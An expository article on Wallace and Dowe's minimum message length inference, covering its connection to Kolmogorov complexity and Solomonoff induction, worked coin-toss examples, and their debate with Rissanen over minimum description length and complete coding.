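# David Dowe's work with Chris Wallace on minimum message length and Kolmogorov complexity

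## Message lengths and Kolmogorov complexity

David Dowe and Chris Wallace, colleagues at Monash University in Melbourne, worked together from the early 1990s on minimum message length (MML), a method of statistical inference that Wallace had begun with David Boulton in 1968. In MML, the best hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest message, which first states the hypothesis and then encodes the data as if the hypothesis were true. *Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Wallace and Dowe, 1999) connected MML with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string. Both start from the same mathematical relation between how probable something is and how briefly it can be written down.

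### Probabilities as code lengths

A fair coin tossed n times has 2^n possible outcomes, each with probability 2^(−n), and it takes n binary digits to give each one its own label. So an event of probability p = 2^(−n) takes n = −log₂ p bits to encode.

When events are not equally probable, an efficient code gives shorter codewords to the more probable ones. Dowe (2010), in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models, Statistical Consistency, Invariance and Uniqueness*, works through an example with five events, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16. Huffman's procedure repeatedly joins the two least probable events into one until a single tree remains, and the coder then reads each codeword off the branches. The codewords are 0, 10, 111, 1100 and 1101. Their lengths are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4 bits, which exactly equal −log₂ p for events of probability p. The average is 1.875 bits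 per event, compared with 3 bits for codewords of equal length.

None of those codewords is the beginning of another. A code with this property is called a prefix code, and a receiver reading it from left to right knows at once where each codeword ends. The set 0, 01, 11 is not a prefix code. A receiver who sees a 0 and then a long run of 1s has to count the 1s to the end of the run before knowing whether the first codeword was 0 or 01.

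By Kraft's inequality, a prefix code with lengths l₁, l₂, and so on exists if and only if the terms 2^(−l) add up to no more than 1. Short codewords are therefore scarce in the same way as high probabilities, because there is a total of 1 to share out. Anyone who picks a prefix code has in effect given each event a probability of 2^(−l), and Dowe shows by simple calculus that the average length is least when these implied probabilities are the true ones. If −log₂ p is not a whole number, the coder can round it up, which adds less than one bit. A sender who encodes a long record as one event adds that fraction only once, so the theory ignores it. With natural logarithms the unit is the nit, about 1.44 bits.

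### Bayes's rule as a two-part message

Let H be a hypothesis and D the data. Bayes's rule gives the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in:

Pr(H|D) = Pr(H) Pr(D|H) / Pr(D)

Pr(H) is the prior, the probability of H before anyone has seen the data. Pr(D) is the same whichever hypothesis one considers, so the most probable hypothesis is the one that maximises Pr(H) Pr(D|H). Logarithms preserve order, which means that the same hypothesis minimises

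−log Pr(H) − log Pr(D|H)

The first term is the length of the code that states H, and the second is the length of the data in a code that would be ideal if H were true. A hypothesis with a low prior takes longer to state, so it is preferred only if it shortens the encoded data by more than that extra length. The difference between two total lengths is the logarithm of the odds between the hypotheses, so a message 10 bits shorter means a hypothesis about a thousand times more probable.

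According to Dowe, Wallace advocated the Bayesian position and Boulton the most concise encoding, and they found that their positions were equivalent. In *An information measure for classification* (1968), Wallace and Boulton wanted to sort a set of things into classes on the basis of many measurements, without fixing the number of classes beforehand. Their message gives each class a label and describes how each attribute varies within it. Then, for each thing, it gives the class label and the measurements, in a code suited to that class.

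Adding classes always improves the fit, so fit alone cannot determine how many there are. But each new class also adds a description to the message. The total length therefore reaches a minimum at some particular number of classes, and Wallace and Boulton did not need a separate stopping rule, as other methods of the time did. They noted that the length of the class descriptions corresponds to minus the logarithm of a prior probability.

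Wallace and Boulton tested the measure with a program called Snob, which ran on the University of Sydney's KDF 9 computer. It classified 217 seal skulls from six species, using about 30 measurements of each. They gave it no information on sex or place of capture. Snob found seven classes, which matched the male and female groups of the better-represented species fairly well. One class held 59 of the 60 males of *A. tropicalis gazella*, and another held 17 of the 18 females. Snob did not separate *A. pusillus* from *A. doriferus*, which Wallace and Boulton could hardly tell apart by looking at the skulls. It also grouped seven young males of another species with the females. The trial showed that the measure worked on one data set, but not that it worked better than other methods, because Wallace and Boulton had not yet scored the classifications that rival programs produced.

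Wallace and Boulton expected the objection that nobody can know the form of the prior, and answered that its shape matters little. They took it to be flat over a range based on the spread of the observed values, though a strict Bayesian might complain that this uses the data to set the prior. They argued that the important part of the message length comes from how precisely one states a parameter within that range.

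### How precisely to state an estimate

The derivation from Bayes's rule applies directly only when each hypothesis has a probability above zero. A coin's bias θ, its chance of landing heads, can be any number between 0 and 1. A prior over such a range gives each point a density h(θ) rather than a probability, and stating an exact value would take infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round. For the mean of n measurements with standard deviation σ, Wallace and Boulton had already found that the best spacing between the values the sender may state is σ√(12/n). Wallace and Freeman (1987) developed a general approximation in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*.

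For one parameter the reasoning is short. Suppose the sender states θ to a spacing δ.

- The prior probability of the stated interval is about h(θ)δ, so it costs −log(h(θ)δ) to name it. A finer spacing costs more.
- Rounding moves the stated value away from the best one by up to δ/2, and a code built on a slightly wrong value makes the data longer. The damage depends on the Fisher information F(θ), which measures how sharply the data are expected to pin down the parameter. Formally it is the expected curvature of −log f(x|θ), where f(x|θ) is the probability of the data x given θ. The average squared rounding error is δ²/12, and half the curvature times that is Fδ²/24.

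The sum of the two costs is least at δ = √(12/F), where the rounding cost comes to exactly half a nit. Putting that spacing back in gives the Wallace-Freeman message length:

−log h(θ) + ½ log F(θ) − log f(x|θ) + ½(1 − log 12)

The MML estimate is the θ that minimizes the message length. For the mean of n measurements, F is n/σ², and the spacing from 1968 follows as a special case.

The best spacing is about three and a half standard errors. A rounding error spread evenly over an interval of that width has the same standard deviation as the sampling error in the estimate, so finer digits would mostly be noise.

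The formula also gives the same answer however one expresses the parameter. Describing the coin by its odds of heads instead of its chance of heads changes h and √F by the same factor. Only their ratio enters the message length, so the inferred coin is the same. By contrast, the peak of a posterior density can move under such a change.

The exact method being approximated is called strict MML. The sender and receiver agree on a code book before any data arrive. The code book divides all possible data sets into groups and assigns one estimate to each, and the best code book is the one with the shortest expected two-part message. This code book is hard to find because moving one data set to another group changes the probabilities and best estimates of both groups, and therefore the lengths of many messages. Wallace and Freeman judged strict MML computationally infeasible, and Dowe makes an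 exception only for the simplest cases, such as coin tossing.

### A hundred tosses of a coin

An ordered record of 100 tosses with 70 heads has probability θ^70 (1−θ)^30, and the Fisher information for 100 tosses is 100/(θ(1−θ)). With a uniform prior, h(θ) = 1, the message is shortest at θ = 70.5/101, or 0.698. This is slightly closer to one half than the observed proportion of 0.70, because the Fisher information is lowest at one half, so the intervals there are wider and take fewer bits to state.

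At that estimate, F is about 474 and the spacing √(12/F) is about 0.16. Roughly nine values spaced by this formula would cover the range from 0 to 1. (A real code book would list fixed values and the sender would use the nearest; the formula is simpler and places the estimate at the centre of the interval.) Naming the interval takes 1.84 nits, the data take 61.09 and rounding adds 0.50, for a total of 63.43 nits, or 91.5 bits. A sender who assumes a fair coin has no bias to name and needs 69.31 nits, or 100 bits.

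Stating the bias to two decimal places would have made the message about 2.3 nits longer. Rounding would then have added almost nothing to the length, but naming one of a hundred intervals would have taken 4.61 nits.

With fewer heads the comparison can go the other way:

| Heads in 100 | Estimate | Naming it | Data | Rounding | Total (nits) | Fair coin (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.698 | 1.84 | 61.09 | 0.50 | 63.43 | 69.31 |
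| 60 | 0.599 | 1.77 | 67.30 | 0.50 | 69.57 | 69.31 |
| 55 | 0.550 | 1.76 | 68.81 | 0.50 | 71.07 | 69.31 |

At 55 and 60 heads, a biased coin fits the data better than a fair one, but the better fit shortens the message by less than stating the bias lengthens it. At 61 heads, the biased-coin message becomes the shorter one. This assumes that "fair" and "biased" take equally long to state, which amounts to giving them equal prior probability. With equal priors, 70 heads favours the biased coin by odds of about 360 to 1.

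The sender could also leave out the estimate. A one-part code averages the probability of the record over every possible bias and encodes the record using that average. Under the uniform prior the average is 70! × 30! / 101!, which gives a length of 63.26 nits. This is shorter than the two-part message because it counts the contribution of every bias, while the two-part code uses only one. The difference is only about 0.17 nits, however, and the two-part message includes an estimate of the coin's bias, whereas the one-part message supports predictions without giving an estimate.

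### Programs as codes

In the coin example, the sender and receiver had agreed beforehand that the data were tosses of a coin with a constant bias. That agreement does not help them shorten a record that strictly alternates between heads and tails. The record has 50 heads, and the two-part code would need about 103 bits for it, though anyone could describe it in a few words. To allow for every regularity that a computation could reproduce, the sender and receiver can agree on a computer instead of a family of coins.

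The Turing machine is the standard abstract computer. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table lists, for each state and each symbol under the head, what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. The machine stops when it enters a designated state. Dowe's example is a machine that adds two numbers written as runs of 1s with a blank between them. The head moves right, fills the blank with a 1, continues to the end of the second run and erases one 1 there, so that 11 and 111 become 11111.

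A universal Turing machine U can imitate any other Turing machine. For each machine M there is a fixed prefix c_M such that U, given c_M followed by any string s, prints what M would print given s alone. In modern terms, c_M is an interpreter or a compiler.

The Kolmogorov complexity K_U(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest input that makes U print x and then stop. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this definition independently in the mid-1960s. Ray Solomonoff had got there earlier by way of prediction, asking how probable it is that U prints x when its input is random, as if from tosses of a fair coin. Each particular input s then turns up with probability 2^(−length(s)), and the algorithmic probability of x is the sum over all the inputs that work:

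P_U(x) = Σ 2^(−length(s)), over every s from which U prints x and stops

The inputs have to form a prefix code, or the sum could be infinite. (Solomonoff's original version also counted inputs that make U print x followed by something more.) The shortest input contributes the largest term, 2^(−K_U(x)), so −log₂ P_U(x) cannot exceed K_U(x). P_U(x) and K_U(x) are related much like the two coin codes. P_U(x) includes every input that yields x, as the one-part code included every bias, while K_U(x) uses only the shortest.

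Most strings have no program much shorter than the string itself. By Kraft's inequality, at most 2^(n−10) programs have a length of n−10 bits or less, so at most one in 1,024 strings of length n has a complexity 10 or more bits below n.

No program can compute K_U(x) for every x. Trying all inputs in order of length until one prints x doesn't work, because some inputs run forever and Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them. There is also a direct proof by contradiction. If a program for K_U existed, a second program could use it to search through all strings and print the first whose complexity exceeds some large number n. The second program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the digits of n, which for large enough n is far shorter than n bits. It would therefore print a string that, by construction, no input so short can produce. Any program that prints x does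 give an upper bound, since K_U(x) can't be greater than that program's length.

The definition depends on U, though only within limits. Let V be another universal machine. If s is the shortest input that makes V print x, then c_V followed by s makes U print x, and so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length(c_V)

The same holds with U and V exchanged. Changing the machine therefore shifts the complexity of every string by at most a constant, which depends on the two machines and not on x. This guarantee is strong for very long strings but may not help much with ordinary data. The biased coin's message was 8.5 bits shorter than the fair coin's, whereas an interpreter can easily be hundreds of bits long. Dowe regards the choice of machine as Bayesian, in effect a choice of prior. Wallace and Dowe had put forward this view in 1999, when they recast the two-part message as the input to a Turing machine.

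## How the 1999 paper joins MML to Kolmogorov complexity

When a universal Turing machine reads random bits, a string that it can print from a 20-bit input has a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. A string that needs a 60-bit input generally has a far smaller probability. Another machine would need different inputs to print the same strings, so it would give them different probabilities. Choosing a machine therefore means choosing a prior over strings before seeing any data. In *Rejoinder*, their 1999 reply to comments on the paper, Wallace and Dowe wrote that Kolmogorov complexity "would also appear to insist that we use Bayesian priors".

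### An input in two parts

MML also needs a prior over hypotheses, and Wallace and Dowe get one by requiring the input to have two parts. The machine prints nothing while it reads the first part, which only programs it with a hypothesis H. It then reads the second part, which is the data D in an efficient code for H, and prints D. In these terms, Dowe defines the MML inference as the hypothesis in the first part of the shortest such input.

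Given random input, a machine programmed with H behaves like the process that H describes. Suppose H gives the probabilities of the five events in the Huffman example, and the first part of the input has loaded the machine with their codewords. If the rest of the input is random, the machine prints each event with exactly the probability that H gives it. It prints the first event, whose codeword is 0, half the time, and the second, whose codeword is 10, a quarter of the time.

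Now suppose the first part is 20 bits long. A random input begins with those 20 bits with probability 2^(−20), which serves as the prior of H. If the data are the second event followed by the first, the second part takes 2 + 1 bits. The whole input is 23 bits long and has probability 2^(−23), which equals 2^(−20) × 1/4 × 1/2. In general,

2^(−length of the two-part input) = Pr(H) Pr(D|H)

and so the shortest two-part input states the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability.

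A two-part input makes the machine print D and stop, so it can't be shorter than K_U(D), the length of the shortest input that does this. It is usually a little longer because its first part has to state a hypothesis. In this sense MML is Kolmogorov complexity with a restriction on the form of the input.

Most of this construction was already in a Monash technical report, Wallace and Georgeff's *A General Objective for Inductive Inference* (1983). They defined an explanation of data as a two-part input to a Turing machine. The first part describes a probabilistic Turing machine, which chooses among its possible moves at random with stated probabilities. The second part lists the moves this machine made in producing the data, using a Huffman code fitted to those probabilities.

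Wallace and Georgeff added two conditions. The machine must be able to decode each independent item of data using only the first part and that item's codeword, so the first part has to contain whatever the items have in common. The whole input must also be shorter than the data to count as an explanation.

Wallace and Georgeff tried the definition on a problem from Gaines (1976), who wanted to infer the structure of an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, from the string CAAAB/BBAAB/CAAB/BBAB/CAB/BBB/CB. Automata with more states made the string more probable, up to seven states. Gaines had no formal way of comparing automata of different sizes, but suggested that the one with four states was perhaps the most satisfactory. Wallace and Georgeff added the length of the automaton's description to the length of the string encoded with it, and four states gave the shortest total.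 The seven-state automaton gave the shortest encoding of the string, but its total exceeded the 66 bits that the string takes without any theory.

*False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (Wallace, 1996), which goes back to a 1989 report, described MML as an application of Solomonoff's general approach, which is closely related to Kolmogorov's. The 1999 paper set out this existing link formally, alongside the readings of MML as probability and as compression. Wallace and Dowe called it only a first step.

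### Averaging over hypotheses or naming one

The 1999 paper sorts the earlier theory into two streams. Stream one is the work of Kolmogorov and Chaitin on the shortest input that prints a string, and stream two is Solomonoff's sum over all such inputs. Numerically they are close. By the coding theorem, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states in a convenient form, there are constants c₁ and c₂ that depend only on the machine, such that

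c₁ 2^(−K_U(x)) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ c₂ 2^(−K_U(x))

The gap between −log₂ P_U(x) and K_U(x) depends on how much of the sum comes from the shortest input. If the gap is one bit, the shortest input contributes half of the sum. This share is the posterior probability of the shortest input, given that the machine printed x.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that a code averaging over all hypotheses is never longer than the best two-part code, up to a constant. This holds because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as its largest term. The difference in length shrinks as one hypothesis comes to dominate the sum.

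Wallace and Dowe separate prediction from the choice of a hypothesis because the two serve different purposes. Someone who only wants to predict doesn't need to choose one hypothesis, and generally does better by averaging over them. The average is often not one of the hypotheses. For example, suppose a coin's probability of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, and the two are equally likely. Averaging gives two heads in a row a probability of (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34, and two tails in a row the same. No coin with a constant bias gives both of these probabilities, because two heads and two tails are equally likely only if the coin is fair, and a fair coin gives each of them a probability of 0.25.

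For Wallace and Dowe, inference aims at a general statement about the process behind the data. In their example, a chemist with competing hypotheses about molecular bonds could in principle carry a weighted average of them all through every later calculation, but this would rarely be worth the effort. They did recommend averaging for prediction, especially when two very different models have almost the same message length. Choosing the best hypothesis also doesn't discard the others, because the differences in message length still give the odds between them. Anyone who wants to minimize a particular loss can use those odds to do so.

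Dowe goes further and maintains that inference needs a two-part construction. He cites theorems that Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover published in 1991, which he says support the general optimality of two-part inference, in that it converges to the correct answer as efficiently as possible. That is a good reason to trust the hypothesis in the first part, but it doesn't show that only two-part inference converges. A simpler argument for two parts is that the aim is to state a hypothesis, which a code that averages over hypotheses doesn't do.

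### What belongs in the second part

Paul Vitányi's *Meaningful Information* points out that one can write the shortest description of any string as a two-part code. The first part gives the number i of a Turing machine T_i in a standard list, and the second gives a program p from which T_i prints the string. This two-part form may make it seem that Kolmogorov complexity already provides a hypothesis without any added requirement.

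But the boundary between i and p does not have to separate the pattern from the noise. For example, if T_i is the universal machine, the entire pattern is in p, and i contains no information about the data.

Jorma Rissanen, who founded the related method of minimum description length (MDL) in 1978, considered a similar sum, K(y) + K(x|y), in discussing the paper. Here x is the data, y is a string that represents a hypothesis, and K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y. By analogy with MML, the sum is the shortest code length for the pair.

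The sum K(y) + K(x|y) is a reasonable length for the pair, up to small terms, but it fails as a rule for choosing y. The sum is about K(x) when y is the empty string, because K(y) is then negligible, and also when y is x itself, because K(x|y) is then negligible. No other y can do better by more than a small term, so an empty hypothesis and one that merely repeats the data tie for the shortest length.

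Wallace and Dowe avoid this by requiring the second part to encode the data given H and nothing else, in the code that would be efficient if H were true. The length of the second part is −log₂ Pr(D|H), even if another method could compress the data further.

The alternating record of 100 tosses illustrates the difference. Suppose it takes 5 bits to state that the coin is fair and 20 bits to state that the record alternates. In MML, the message is then 5 + 100 = 105 bits long under the fair-coin hypothesis and about 20 bits long under the alternating rule. If the second part of the message may be any program that prints the record, the fair-coin message shrinks to about 5 + 20 = 25 bits, because the program can produce the alternation itself. That is nearly as short as the message under the alternating rule, even though the fair-coin hypothesis explains nothing about the record.

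Vitányi and Ming Li (1999), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, address this with a condition. Their "ideal MDL", an abstraction from both MDL and MML, takes Solomonoff's universal probability as the prior and minimises the length of the hypothesis plus that of the data given the hypothesis. Roughly, the principle is valid when the data are random relative to every hypothesis under consideration and the hypotheses are random relative to the prior. "Random" here means that no program describes the data much more briefly than the hypothesis's own code does. The alternating record is far from random relative to a fair coin, so it fails the condition.

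The condition specifies when Kolmogorov complexity and ordinary Bayesian code lengths agree. Nobody can verify it in general, because that would require knowing that no shorter program exists. Wallace and Dowe's two-part input doesn't depend on the condition, since H determines the code for the second part.

### Whether the choice of machine washes out

A change of universal machine alters every Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that the field usually treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proves only theorems that hold for every universal machine. That is sensible for theorems, but it doesn't follow that the choice is insignificant for an inference from a particular set of data.

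Suppose that on machine U the shortest two-part inputs for some data are 400 bits under hypothesis A and 410 bits under hypothesis B. The odds favour A by 2^10, or about a thousand to one. Machine V has a built-in instruction that lets B be stated in 15 fewer bits and doesn't affect A. The lengths on V are therefore 400 and 395 bits, and the odds favour B by 32 to 1. The odds switch to B whenever the difference in length shifts by more than 10 bits in B's favour, as it would if A's input became 6 bits longer and B's became 6 bits shorter.

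A few bits can decide a real inference. Wallace and Georgeff fitted straight lines to a set of points in a square, treating some of the points as noise. Stating the points without a theory took 317.7 bits. The best explanation with one line took 294.9 bits, and the best with two lines took 298.7. A language in which two-line theories took 4 fewer bits to state would have made two lines the better explanation, though either would still have been better than no theory.

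More data can settle such a case. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the message for a biased coin was 8.5 bits shorter than the message for a fair one, so a machine that needed 10 more bits to state a bias would make the fair coin's message shorter. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the biased coin's advantage is about 114 bits, and its message would still be shorter even if stating the bias took 100 more bits. The advantage grows roughly in proportion to the number of tosses, while the number of extra bits needed to state the bias stays fixed.

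Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives general results of this kind for prediction. A mixture is a predictor that averages over many others with prior weights w. If the loss on each prediction is −log₂ of the probability given to what happened, the mixture's total loss on any sequence exceeds that of predictor i by at most −log₂ w(i), which is exactly the length of the codeword that would name predictor i. So if the right predictor takes 100 more bits to state on one machine than on another, using the first machine may add up to 100 bits to the total loss, however long the sequence is.

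If a computable process generates the data and the mixture includes that process, the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever its weights. But Sterkenburg notes that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other.

Several other works from 2026 address the same problem. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data drawn from one machine's prior and tested on another's. If the two machines' complexities differ by at most c bits, the prior weight of any hypothesis can grow by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million for c = 10. The performance guarantee has the same form, except that the training error is multiplied by 4^c. For c = 100 that factor is about 10^60, which is too large for the guarantee to be of much use at any realistic training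 error.

Averaging over the machines as well still means deciding how much weight each one gets. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over machines and finds that the resulting class of priors is equivalent to the one that ordinary Solomonoff induction already offers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes a convention in which everyone would agree on one simple reference machine. People could still write programs in their own language, provided that they counted its interpreter as part of their stated background information. This keeps the hidden constants small and makes people's assumptions visible, but does not eliminate those assumptions.

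Wallace and Dowe treated the choice of Turing machine like any other prior, and advocated using prior knowledge where it exists. They remarked that an unspecified constant in a formula leaves ample room to include, or even conceal, many kinds of prior.

Wallace and Dowe were also wary of larger error terms. In their reply to the mathematician Alexander Shen, they praised his exposition of the relation between two-part complexity and inference but remained cautious about applying inequalities with unquantified O(log n) terms. Such a term grows no faster than some multiple of log n, but the theorem doesn't give the multiple. For a string of n = 1,000 bits, log₂ n is about 10. If the multiple is 3, the term is 30 bits, enough to change the odds between two hypotheses by a factor of about a billion. A result that is correct for very long strings may therefore not determine which hypothesis to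 choose for the data at hand.

### Uncomputability and smaller languages

If the first part of the input can be any program, no procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest two-part input, for the same reason that no program can compute K_U(x) for every x. Wallace and Dowe accepted this, writing that Barron and Cover's results suggest that MML behaves well even for the family of all sources with computable probabilities, but that the MML estimator for that family is not computable.

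Better mathematics won't remove the obstacle, at least for prediction, because no computable method can eventually learn to predict every computable sequence. Sterkenburg shows this by adapting an argument that Hilary Putnam made in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Given any computable method, we can build a sequence one bit at a time by calculating the method's prediction and then writing down a bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the method is, but the method never learns to predict it.

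Practical MML does not try to cover every pattern. The two-part argument does not depend on the machine being universal. It requires only that the receiver can tell where the first part ends, that each first part picks out a hypothesis, and that the hypothesis supplies a code for the data. A machine that can describe only coin biases meets those requirements, as does one that can describe only classes of skulls. Wallace and Georgeff required only that the length of each statement in the language be about minus the logarithm of the prior probability of wanting to make it.

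A small language makes the lengths computable, or at least possible to approximate, and it makes the prior explicit. An investigator can check whether the code for a number of classes or a bias assigns sensible lengths, which is much harder to do with the instruction table of a universal machine. But a small language has no short descriptions for some patterns. A language of coin biases, for example, can't describe the alternating record briefly. The investigator has to suspect such a pattern and extend the language, for instance to automata, where two states are enough. Choosing the language therefore requires some of the judgment that the theory seemed to make unnecessary, and the search can still be hard. Wallace and Georgeff had exact methods only for small problems and otherwise relied on heuristics.

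Shen raised the further difficulty that real computers have limited resources. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores how long it runs or how long anyone would need to find it. For example, a million bits from a good pseudorandom generator that started from a secret 128-bit number have very low complexity, because a short program containing that number prints them all. But an investigator who doesn't know the number might have to try up to 2^128 possibilities, and no feasible search could distinguish the bits from fair coin tosses. Wallace and Dowe agreed that no unrestricted Turing machine exists, and wrote that the effect of resource limits on the theory "remains to be properly explored".

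## The dispute with Rissanen over minimum description length

Rissanen's original version of minimum description length (MDL) also used a two-part message, and for ordinary models it gave nearly the same lengths as MML. But MML uses the length to choose one fully specified hypothesis, such as a coin with a 0.698 chance of heads, and relies on a prior. MDL mainly uses it to choose a model class, a family of hypotheses that differ only in their parameter values. An MDL user would ask whether to treat the coin as fair or as having some unknown bias, and would try to answer without a prior that expresses anyone's beliefs.

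According to Monash University's *Comparison of MDL and MML*, the Royal Statistical Society discussed the two methods together in 1987. In 1999 *The Computer Journal* published papers from both sides, and each side commented on the other's. In their comment on Rissanen, *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding*, Wallace and Dowe doubted that "model class" always has a clear meaning. If we sort polynomials by degree, x³² is more complex than x²³. If we sort them by the number of multiplications needed, the order reverses, because five squarings produce x³² while x²³ takes at least six multiplications. MML doesn't avoid this choice entirely, since a prior over polynomials also has to favour some over others. But an MML user can compare two particular polynomials without first deciding which class each belongs to.

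### Complete coding

A two-part message is somewhat inefficient. The estimate in the first part rules out every data set for which the sender would have stated a different estimate, yet the code for the second part still reserves codewords for those data sets. Rissanen's "complete coding", from 1996, removes those codewords and shortens the rest.

*Introduction to minimum message length inference* (Makalic and Schmidt, 2022) tabulates the strict MML code book for ten tosses of a coin, with a uniform prior on its bias. The code book has only four estimates: 0 for no heads, 0.25 for one to four heads, 0.70 for five to nine and 1 for ten. A receiver who reads 0.70 therefore knows that there were between five and nine heads. A coin with that bias produces such a count 92% of the time, so complete coding can divide the probability of each record that is still possible by 0.92, which shortens the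 message by about 0.08 nits.

This does no harm if the sender keeps the same four estimates, but they are no longer the best ones. Ordinary two-part coding has a best spacing between estimates, and Wallace and Dowe sketched a proof that there is none under complete coding. Halving the spacing doubles the number of estimates, so naming one takes an extra log 2, or 0.69 nits. Each estimate now covers about half as many data sets, so removing the codewords for all the others typically doubles the probability of those that remain, which saves the same 0.69 nits. The saving is usually larger, because each estimate can be left with the data sets it fits best while the rest are assigned to its new neighbours. The same reasoning applies to the next halving.

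The process ends when each estimate stands for a single number of heads. Ten tosses have 11 possible counts, all equally probable under the uniform prior, so naming one takes log 11 = 2.40 nits. If there were seven heads, the first part of the message states 0.7, and the second part only has to identify which of the 120 possible orders occurred. These orders are equally probable whatever the coin's bias, so the second part takes log 120 = 4.79 nits. The message would be just as long if the code book listed 0.2 for seven heads, so the estimate is only a label for the count. The total of 7.19 nits is the length of the one-part code.

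Wallace and Dowe concluded that complete coding, taken this far, removes the reason to expect good estimates from a two-part code. They accepted that this objection does not apply to someone who only wants to choose a model class, since the one-part length works well for that. They were criticizing MDL users who also trusted the estimates. They also asked why the shortening should stop at the estimate, since a receiver who knows the preferred class could equally rule out the data for which another class would have been preferred.

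In ordinary problems, the MML message is only slightly longer than the one-part code. For 1,000 tosses of a coin, Wallace and Dowe put the average excess at 0.175 nits, and the excess for any particular number of heads at less than 1.14 nits. They thought this reduction in length too small to risk spoiling the estimates.

### An example where MML does badly

Wallace and Dowe found a problem where the waste is large. Each of N measurements falls at random in an interval of width 1 whose centre, μ, is unknown. Before the data arrive, μ is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of length R. The instrument records values to a precision of a. Suppose that N = 10, R = 100 and a = 0.001, and that the largest measurement exceeds the smallest by s = 0.8.

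Every measurement must lie within half a unit of μ. Ten measurements that span 0.8 therefore leave an interval of width 1 − s = 0.2 in which μ could be, and every value in it fits equally well. If the measurements spanned almost the full unit, hardly any values of μ would fit. The code book has to serve those data too, so it must list values only 0.001 apart, which makes 100,000 of them. Naming one takes 11.51 nits. The ten measurements then take log 1,000 = 6.91 nits each, for a total of 80.59 nits. Most of the precision in μ is wasted, since 500 values spaced 0.2 apart would have done for these data. (The usual formula for the spacing is no help, because the Fisher information does not exist for this model.)

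Complete coding recovers much of the loss. The sender states the midpoint between the largest and smallest measurements as the estimate of μ. If μ has the stated value, the midpoint agrees with it to the nearest 0.001 with probability aN = 0.01. Conditioning on that agreement saves −log 0.01 = 4.61 nits and brings the total to 75.99. The calculation does not use the sample range s, so complete coding gives the same length for every data set.

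The ideal one-part length does vary with s. Only a fraction (1 − s)/R of the possible values of μ could have produced the data, and each of those values gives the data probability a^N. The average probability is therefore (1 − s)a^N/R, so the length is 75.29 nits.

Wallace and Dowe matched this with a message in three parts. The first part states s, whose distribution does not depend on μ, so the sender can encode it without an estimate of μ. The density of s is N(N−1)(1−s)s^(N−2), or 3.02 at s = 0.8, and stating s takes 5.80 nits. From s, the receiver knows that a spacing of 0.2 is fine enough, so the second part names one of 500 values, which takes 6.21 nits. The third part gives the remaining detail of the measurements in 63.28 nits. The total is 75.29 nits, and by algebra it exactly equals the length of the one-part code for every s.

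| Sample range s | Simple two-part (nits) | Complete coding (nits) | Three-part and one-part (nits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.59 | 75.99 | 74.38 |
| 0.8 | 80.59 | 75.99 | 75.29 |
| 0.9 | 80.59 | 75.99 | 75.99 |
| 0.99 | 80.59 | 75.99 | 78.29 |

At s = 0.99, complete coding gives a shorter code length than even the one-part code. This can happen because the one-part code is shortest on average, but not for every data set. The one-part code averages 75.61 nits here, and complete coding averages only 0.37 nits more.

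Strict MML has a different weakness in this example. Its code book gives short names to whole-number values of μ, longer ones to halves, longer still to quarters, and so on. The average length stays within 0.69 nits of the ideal. But when s is close to 1, the message is much shorter for data whose possible values of μ include a whole number than for data with the same s whose possible values just miss one. The worst case grows without limit as the instrument becomes more precise.

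Statisticians call a quantity like s, whose distribution does not depend on the unknown parameter, an ancillary statistic. Wallace and Dowe proposed three-part coding for other models that have an ancillary statistic. They called the idea tentative and warned that it would not in general reach the one-part ideal.

### Normalised maximum likelihood and its trouble with infinity

To measure a whole model class, Rissanen needed a way to weight its members without relying on anyone's prior beliefs. One candidate is the Jeffreys prior, whose density at each parameter value θ is proportional to √F(θ), the square root of the Fisher information. It assigns the same probabilities however the parameter is expressed. For a coin with probability θ of heads, the density is proportional to 1/√(θ(1−θ)), which favours strongly biased coins.

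The other candidate is normalised maximum likelihood (NML), which Yuri Shtarkov introduced in 1987 and Rissanen adopted in 1996. For each possible data set, take the highest probability that any member of the class gives it. For two tosses of a coin, that is 1 for two heads, 1 for two tails, and 1/4 each for the two mixed orders. These add up to 2.5, so they can't all be probabilities. Dividing by the sum gives 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. In general,

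NML length = −log f(x|θ̂(x)) + log C

where θ̂(x) is the parameter value that fits x best and C is the sum of the highest probabilities over all possible data sets. The penalty log C is the same for every data set. No other code can guarantee a smaller excess over the best-fitting member, because giving one data set a higher probability means giving another a lower one.

For coins, NML and MML hardly differ. With 100 tosses the NML penalty is 2.58 nits, so a sequence with 70 heads takes 63.67 nits, against 63.43 for the MML message. A biased coin gives a shorter code than a fair one from 62 heads under NML and from 61 under MML. The two are so close because, with the Jeffreys prior in the Wallace-Freeman formula, the terms −log h(θ) and ½ log F(θ) add up to a constant. The MML estimate is then the value that fits best, and for large samples and one parameter the MML length exceeds NML's by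 ½(1 + log(π/6)), or 0.18 nits.

Wallace and Dowe objected that the Jeffreys prior depends on the measuring instrument. They imagined an observer inside a circular railway track, away from its centre, trying to locate a train moving at a fixed speed. The observer can locate the train more precisely on the near side, so the Jeffreys prior assigns more probability to that side. This is absurd as a belief about where the train is, but an MDL user could answer that the density is only a coding device and does not express a belief.

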